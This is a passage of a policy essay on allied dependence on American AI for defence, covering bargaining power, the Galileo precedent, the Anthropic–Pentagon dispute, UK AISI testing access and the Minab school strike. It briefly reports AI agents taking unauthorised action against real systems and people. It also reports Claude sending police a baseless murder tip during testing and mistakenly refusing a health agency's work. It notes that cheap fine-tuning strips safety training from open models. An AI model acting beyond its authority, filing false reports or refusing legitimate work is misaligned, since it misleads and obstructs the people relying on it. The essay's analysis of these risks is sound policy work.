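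Caffarra argues in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on outside options, and that long-term contracts almost never hold. A manufacturer that embeds one company's model in its plant gives that model its trade secrets, prices and correspondence, and soon has no other option. European businesses made the same mistake with American search engines and app stores. They expected fair terms because app stores need apps, but there were millions of apps and only two app stores.

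Both sides' claims are about fallbacks, so the formula can compare them. Suppose integration raises the joint value from 100 to 140 but cuts the manufacturer's fallback from 60 to 20, because its engineers have forgotten how to work without the model. The manufacturer gets 75 both before and after integration, so the supplier takes the whole gain. If the supplier becomes equally dependent and its fallback also falls by 40, the manufacturer gets 95. The dispute therefore depends on whether an American laboratory would need a European factory as much as the factory needed the laboratory.

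Caffarra's app-store example suggests that a manufacturer would not gain bargaining power over an AI laboratory, because a laboratory with fifty industrial customers can afford to lose one. Exclusive partnerships would change that, but a laboratory that could sell to every carmaker has little reason to accept one. Her alternative, a European stack, would still run on American chips for years. Leicht's older advice to own the software that connects users to models would meet part of her objection, because a manufacturer that could switch models would still have a fallback. *Europe 2031* is also more cautious than her summary of it, since it recommends screening foreign investment in manufacturers and opening industrial data to domestic AI developers.

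Defence ministries have a stake in this even if they sign no agreement themselves. A headquarters might run an open model on its own machines while the shipyard that repairs its frigates depends on a single American AI supplier.

### What Galileo achieved

Europe has built an alternative to an American system before. The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Commission proposed Galileo, a European satellite navigation system, in 1999.

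In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object to Galileo's planned encrypted signal for governments. It overlapped a new American military signal, so American forces could not have jammed it in a war zone without jamming their own. Some European governments hesitated, but in March 2002 European transport ministers released €450 million for Galileo's development.

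The EU and the United States reached an agreement in June 2004. The EU changed its encrypted signal so that it no longer interfered with the American one, and both sides adopted a compatible civilian signal, which lets an ordinary phone use both systems. Europe had not yet launched any Galileo satellites, but its willingness to pay for them had been enough to change Washington's aim from stopping the project to making it compatible with GPS.

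Galileo cost much more than planned. Private investors were supposed to pay for most of the satellites, but their consortium collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over. By the time Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, eight years late, it had cost about €10 billion.

The Galileo bargain would be harder to repeat with an AI fallback. A receiver that uses both satellite systems gets a better position than one that uses either alone, whereas adding a weaker model to a stronger one usually contributes little. Galileo was still useful despite arriving eight years late, but a model that late would be obsolete. Galileo's annual cost was fairly stable once the satellites were in orbit, while the cost of training frontier models has more than doubled every year.

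Europe could also meet Washington's objection to Galileo by changing a signal. No design change would stop a rival frontier developer from competing with American companies for customers, and Washington could refuse it chips. Galileo is a much better precedent for a modest fallback on domestic machines, where Europe needs adequate performance and control but does not have to keep pace with anyone.

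### What independence costs the alliance

Money spent on a second AI system cannot be spent on ammunition. Running open models as a fallback would probably cost less than 0.1% of Europe's annual defence spending. The frontier developer Leicht describes would cost about a fifth of that spending every year for four years, and it would add little to NATO's military strength unless Washington withheld its own models.

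Allies that use different models lose less interoperability than allies that use different command software. Two headquarters can exchange an order whichever model drafted it, but only if their systems use the same data formats. The Galileo agreement suggests that allies should settle those formats before either side has much to rebuild. The model's origin also matters, because the Pentagon may soon have to refuse software built on Chinese models.

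Washington may also see an ally's preparations as a move away from the alliance. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio's *America mistreats its allies, but then takes offence when they make arrangements* (2026) describes how Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon undersecretary who shapes its strategy, responded online to the "middle-power strategy" associated with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. The article presents that strategy as an answer to America's own retreat from collective defence.

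A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, warns 35 governments that they cannot combine membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to Brookings. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not name China, so officials could apply the same words to a joint European and Japanese project. Brookings thinks Washington could respond to such a project with chip licence conditions, stricter cloud contracts, semiconductor tariffs or pressure through security ties. It advises middle powers to present the project as a way of strengthening shared supply chains and not to use their industrial strengths as threats.

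How much a fallback provokes Washington probably depends on its form. A ministry that runs an American open-weight model on a secret network does not threaten any company's business. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Washington would dislike even a public European model four months behind the frontier, because it would undercut American sales and give every hostile group frontier abilities after a four-month delay. A coalition that kept its weights private would avoid the second objection.

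Smaller states may also replace an American supplier with a European one that they cannot control either. German officials raised this concern about the French command system Arcadia, and Britain's experience with Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, shows that the fear is reasonable. Britain helped pay for and build Galileo but lost its place in the secure parts of the programme when it left the EU. The government announced in 2018 that British forces would not use the encrypted signal, considered a national system costing £3–5 billion, and dropped the idea in 2020.

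A model is easier to share safely than a satellite, because each partner can keep its own copy of the weights. Belgium could keep running a French model after a dispute with France, but it would be much more exposed if it relied on French command software without holding the source code.

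## How each choice changes safety standards for military AI

An ally that adopts foreign AI also adopts some of its maker's rules. If a Belgian headquarters kept its own copy of a French model, for example, French engineers would still have trained that model to answer some requests and refuse others. The maker's government may want to change those rules, and the ally's own law also applies.

### Who sets the rules

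An AI company limits how customers use its models through a usage policy that forbids certain uses, trained refusals and sometimes filters that detect misuse. In a headquarters disconnected from outside networks, the refusals still work, but the company cannot see whether the customer follows the policy, and filters work only if the supplier installed them on site. Gupta argues that a middle power may know the brand names on its contract without knowing what the systems "were designed to refuse".

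Companies and their governments have already set limits on other countries' wars. Gupta recalls that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. In 2026 the imaging firm Planet Labs stopped releasing most pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

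The ally's own law applies no matter who wrote the software. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which most American allies have ratified, obliges attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. It also obliges states to review whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be illegal. A German commander who bombed a clinic on an American model's advice would be accountable for it under German law.

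The EU's AI Act adds little, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It would still cover a personnel system that an army shares with civilian ministries, and a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has duties as a developer even if some of its customers are armed forces. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI across the twenty were binding.

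### NATO's principles and Washington's change of course

NATO allies agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The principles are a political commitment, so no court enforces them. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a directive on the same subject, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The table compares the two.

| NATO principle | What it asks for | Nearest provision in the American memorandum |
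|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Use that complies with national and international law | Use must comply with applicable laws, policies and guidance |
| Responsibility and accountability | A human who answers for the system's use | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |
| Explainability and traceability | Results that reviewers can understand and trace to their sources | No direct equivalent |
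| Reliability | A defined purpose, and testing for that purpose throughout the system's life | Rigorous testing, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Governability | Operators who can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | Systems must be "steerable" and "controllable" |
| Bias mitigation | Steps to reduce unintended bias in software and data | A ban on embedding "ideological bias", which is a different concern |

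On paper the two have a lot in common, and they differ more in pace and in how much say a supplier has. Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 directive and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden certain uses outright, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The new memorandum's public text has no comparable list, though a classified annex was due within 90 days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

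In the Pentagon's AI strategy, issued in January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

According to ICDS, competition with China led Washington to abandon many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and prioritise speed for its own sake, while Europeans worry about how to introduce AI safely and accountably. ICDS adds that Europeans had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would keep meeting the agreed principles. Buyers can no longer assume this, especially for explainability, and would have to ask for it in the contract.

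International agreement has also weakened. Gupta notes that 35 states endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, compared with about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth's clause led to a public fight with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes.

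The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but would not let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover.

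On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

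Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and signed a formal designation on 3 March. The next morning the Pentagon official negotiating the contract emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here".

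Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. She found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition and that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, which is much easier to show. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

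The judges also considered different risks. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Its lawyers backed away from that claim in California, where Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

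Both findings can be true. When an ally installs a closed model on its own machines, the supplier can't change it afterward, but everything the supplier trained into it beforehand remains. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

### Limits that bind an ally and limits that disappear

An ally gets the limits that the developer chose and has much less power than the Pentagon to change them. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An allied army's medical service could run into the same refusals while planning for a chemical attack. It should ask for the government version and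 a deadline for the supplier to deal with mistaken refusals.

Contractual limits are weaker. Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon or see how the Pentagon used the model, so a supplier's policy on classified work depends largely on the customer keeping its word. Such a policy may also not protect the ally's citizens, since Anthropic's condition on mass surveillance covered only Americans and would not have protected Canadians or Germans.

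Washington could not make Anthropic drop its two conditions, but it could find other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and on 2 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run advanced AI on classified networks. Under Hegseth's clause, "lawful" means lawful for American forces, so a military model developed for the Pentagon might refuse fewer requests than an allied buyer expects. A ministry that wants a human to approve every strike has to put that rule into its own orders and software, because the supplier may drop its rule in the next version.

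Trump's memorandum also contains a protection that allies would like to have: it tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, degrade it, or substantially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A week after he signed it, his administration ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models. An ally could copy the clause into its own contracts, which would help if a company changed its mind but not if the US government issued another such order.

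### Britain's testers

An ally that cannot rely on a supplier's rules has to find out for itself what a model does. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the leading laboratories have voluntarily let it test their models before release. That access broke down in September 2026.

Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it for now. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) called it a second blow in a month for the institute that, according to reports, it would not get these models either. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had asked for models to be held back, according to a Politico story that Stan summarises. An American official said the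 government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners.

The reason makes some sense for a model that finds software flaws. But British agencies use much of the same software, and AISI's job is to find problems the developers missed. Delaying its tests could leave American users less safe as well.

In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits Washington's reversal, which the Telegraph reported on 11 October, to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher writes that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lobbying may not be the whole explanation, because two days earlier Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the Straits Times, a sign that the administration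 was becoming more willing to regulate.

Britain could not have demanded the access back, because AISI has no legal right to it. Few testing bodies have much power. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample authority to act on their results.

Britain owns its staff, test networks and methods, and Washington cannot withdraw them. In September, AISI could still test any model on public sale, and it can test open-weight models without asking anyone, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi models. But Britain lost early access to new models and all access to restricted ones like Mythos 5.1.

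The ability to run its own tests gives a defence ministry a form of independence. These tests can reveal whether a supplier has quietly weakened a service and how a model behaves when it acts by itself. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 AISI recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Butcher mentions a case that Anthropic disclosed, in which Claude tried during testing to send police a tip about an unsolved murder, though it had no real information. In a military headquarters, an agent that behaved like this might report a false sighting that other units acted on.

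An ally cannot rely on American test results alone. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into operational use, with prompts that imitate real tasks. Those tasks are American, so the results may reveal little about how a model handles Polish intercepts or Dutch rules of engagement. Britain's AISI is a civil institute and does not fill this gap for the armed forces. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) argued in October that Britain needs safeguards to match its government's growing military plans for AI.

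### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. An American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. In November, Newsweek described press accounts, citing American officials, attributing the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

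The role of software in the strike is disputed. American forces were using Palantir's Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had. If the target record was out of date, even a perfectly accurate language model could have passed on the error.

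Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. The pace of strikes helps to explain why. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. If two people need half an hour to check a target properly, 21 pairs would have to work around the clock to keep up. Planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets well before the war, which would have given them more time. But target records can go out of date, so someone has to check them again shortly before the strike.

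Software could check the target data without using AI. Each target record would carry the date of the last image that confirmed it, and the software would hold back any target whose image was older than a set limit. It would also compare the target's coordinates with a list of schools, hospitals and other protected places. A separate team should compile that list from separate sources, because a list based on the same outdated intelligence would repeat its mistakes.

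Human review has to be able to change the outcome. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary cannot tell whether a target building is still a barracks. Reviewers need the original image and its date, enough time, and the authority to stop the strike. Their commanders also need to know how often they catch mistakes. An exercise could measure this by planting, say, 50 outdated targets among 1,000 valid ones. If reviewers found only 30, 40% of such errors would get through, and the commander could slow the process or add staff before a war.

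Any force can run that exercise, including one that uses Maven, but building the results into the software is harder for a customer than for an owner. To make the software hold back old targets automatically, NATO would have to ask Palantir to add the rule or find out whether its own staff can, while France could order its suppliers to add it to Arcadia.

### Does more independence make military AI less safe?

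Some critics of middle-power AI programmes worry that more developers would mean more racing. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build a powerful AI first, each able to move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In their model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does.

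How far this applies depends on how close the new developer gets to the leaders. A company a year behind cannot win the race, so the leaders have little reason to cut corners on safety because of it. A joint developer with $500 billion would be a serious competitor, and its governments would be impatient to see results. But the American companies already race without such a rival, and the Pentagon has used the competition between them to get rid of limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. A developer that answered to several democracies might at least offer their armed forces a supplier whose limits those democracies had chosen.

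The risk of theft also grows with every copy of a model's weights. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that leading AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, and a new developer would probably begin with less. If seven coalition members each held a copy, and each had an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 13%. Theft matters much less for a national model that is weaker than the ones anyone can download.

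An air-gapped American model carries the same risk of theft, but buying has safety advantages. The ministry gets a model that specialists have tested and thousands of other customers use, so somebody usually finds the faults quickly. A ministry that waits some months before adopting a new model benefits more. NSPM-11 pushes American agencies to adopt new models sooner by directing them to close the gap between what the public can use and what they can.

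Anyone can remove the safeguards on **open models**. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). A ministry can therefore remove a refusal that gets in the way of legitimate work without waiting for a supplier, but an enemy can do the same with the same model. A ministry that downloads weights already on the internet gives the enemy nothing new. If it paid a national company to build and publish a stronger model, however, the enemy could use that model too.

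A ministry that runs an open model has no supplier watching for misuse or promising to correct dangerous behaviour, so it needs its own testers. If it removes the model's refusals, it should test the model again, because further training can unintentionally change other behaviour.

In practice, the law that applies to an AI system depends more on who uses it than on who supplies it, although supporters of national systems sometimes suggest that these would be subject to stricter European law. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down rules that let police in Hesse and Hamburg analyse personal data automatically. The decision affected Hesse's use of Palantir's software and would have applied equally to a German product. Likewise, French forces must follow the same laws of war whether their targeting system is French or American.

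A state that holds the code can check compliance more easily, but national ownership can weaken outside scrutiny. Secrecy prevents journalists and courts from examining most military systems, and buying without open competition, as France's declaration on defence AI may allow, gives outsiders one less chance to ask questions. France's defence ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021, but its opinions do not bind the government. A state that wants stricter standards for its own systems would have to write them into law or military orders and give someone outside the programme clearance to check compliance.

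Joint buyers could improve safety standards most directly, because their contracts could give test results the legal force that testing bodies mostly lack. If ten ministries agreed to pay for a new version of a model only after it passed a common test, even an American supplier would have to pass to get paid. The ministries could start from NATO's six principles for responsible AI use and define a measure for each, such as the share of the model's statements that an officer can trace to a source.

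Common tests would not settle who may authorise an attack. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, asks what happens when two allies share a system that proposes lethal action faster than a human can review it, and one permits an action the other forbids. NATO has made allied machines work together without agreeing whose threshold applies. Oktenli recommends that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system.

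If one country requires an officer to approve each target and another lets an officer approve a group of twenty, the software could require individual approval whenever the stricter country's sensors, weapons or officers took part. That would slow some joint attacks, and allies short of time would be tempted to leave the stricter country out. The allies should decide in peacetime whether they can accept these consequences. France and Germany have an early chance to do so, because German officials already expect Arcadia and Germany's own platform to exchange information.
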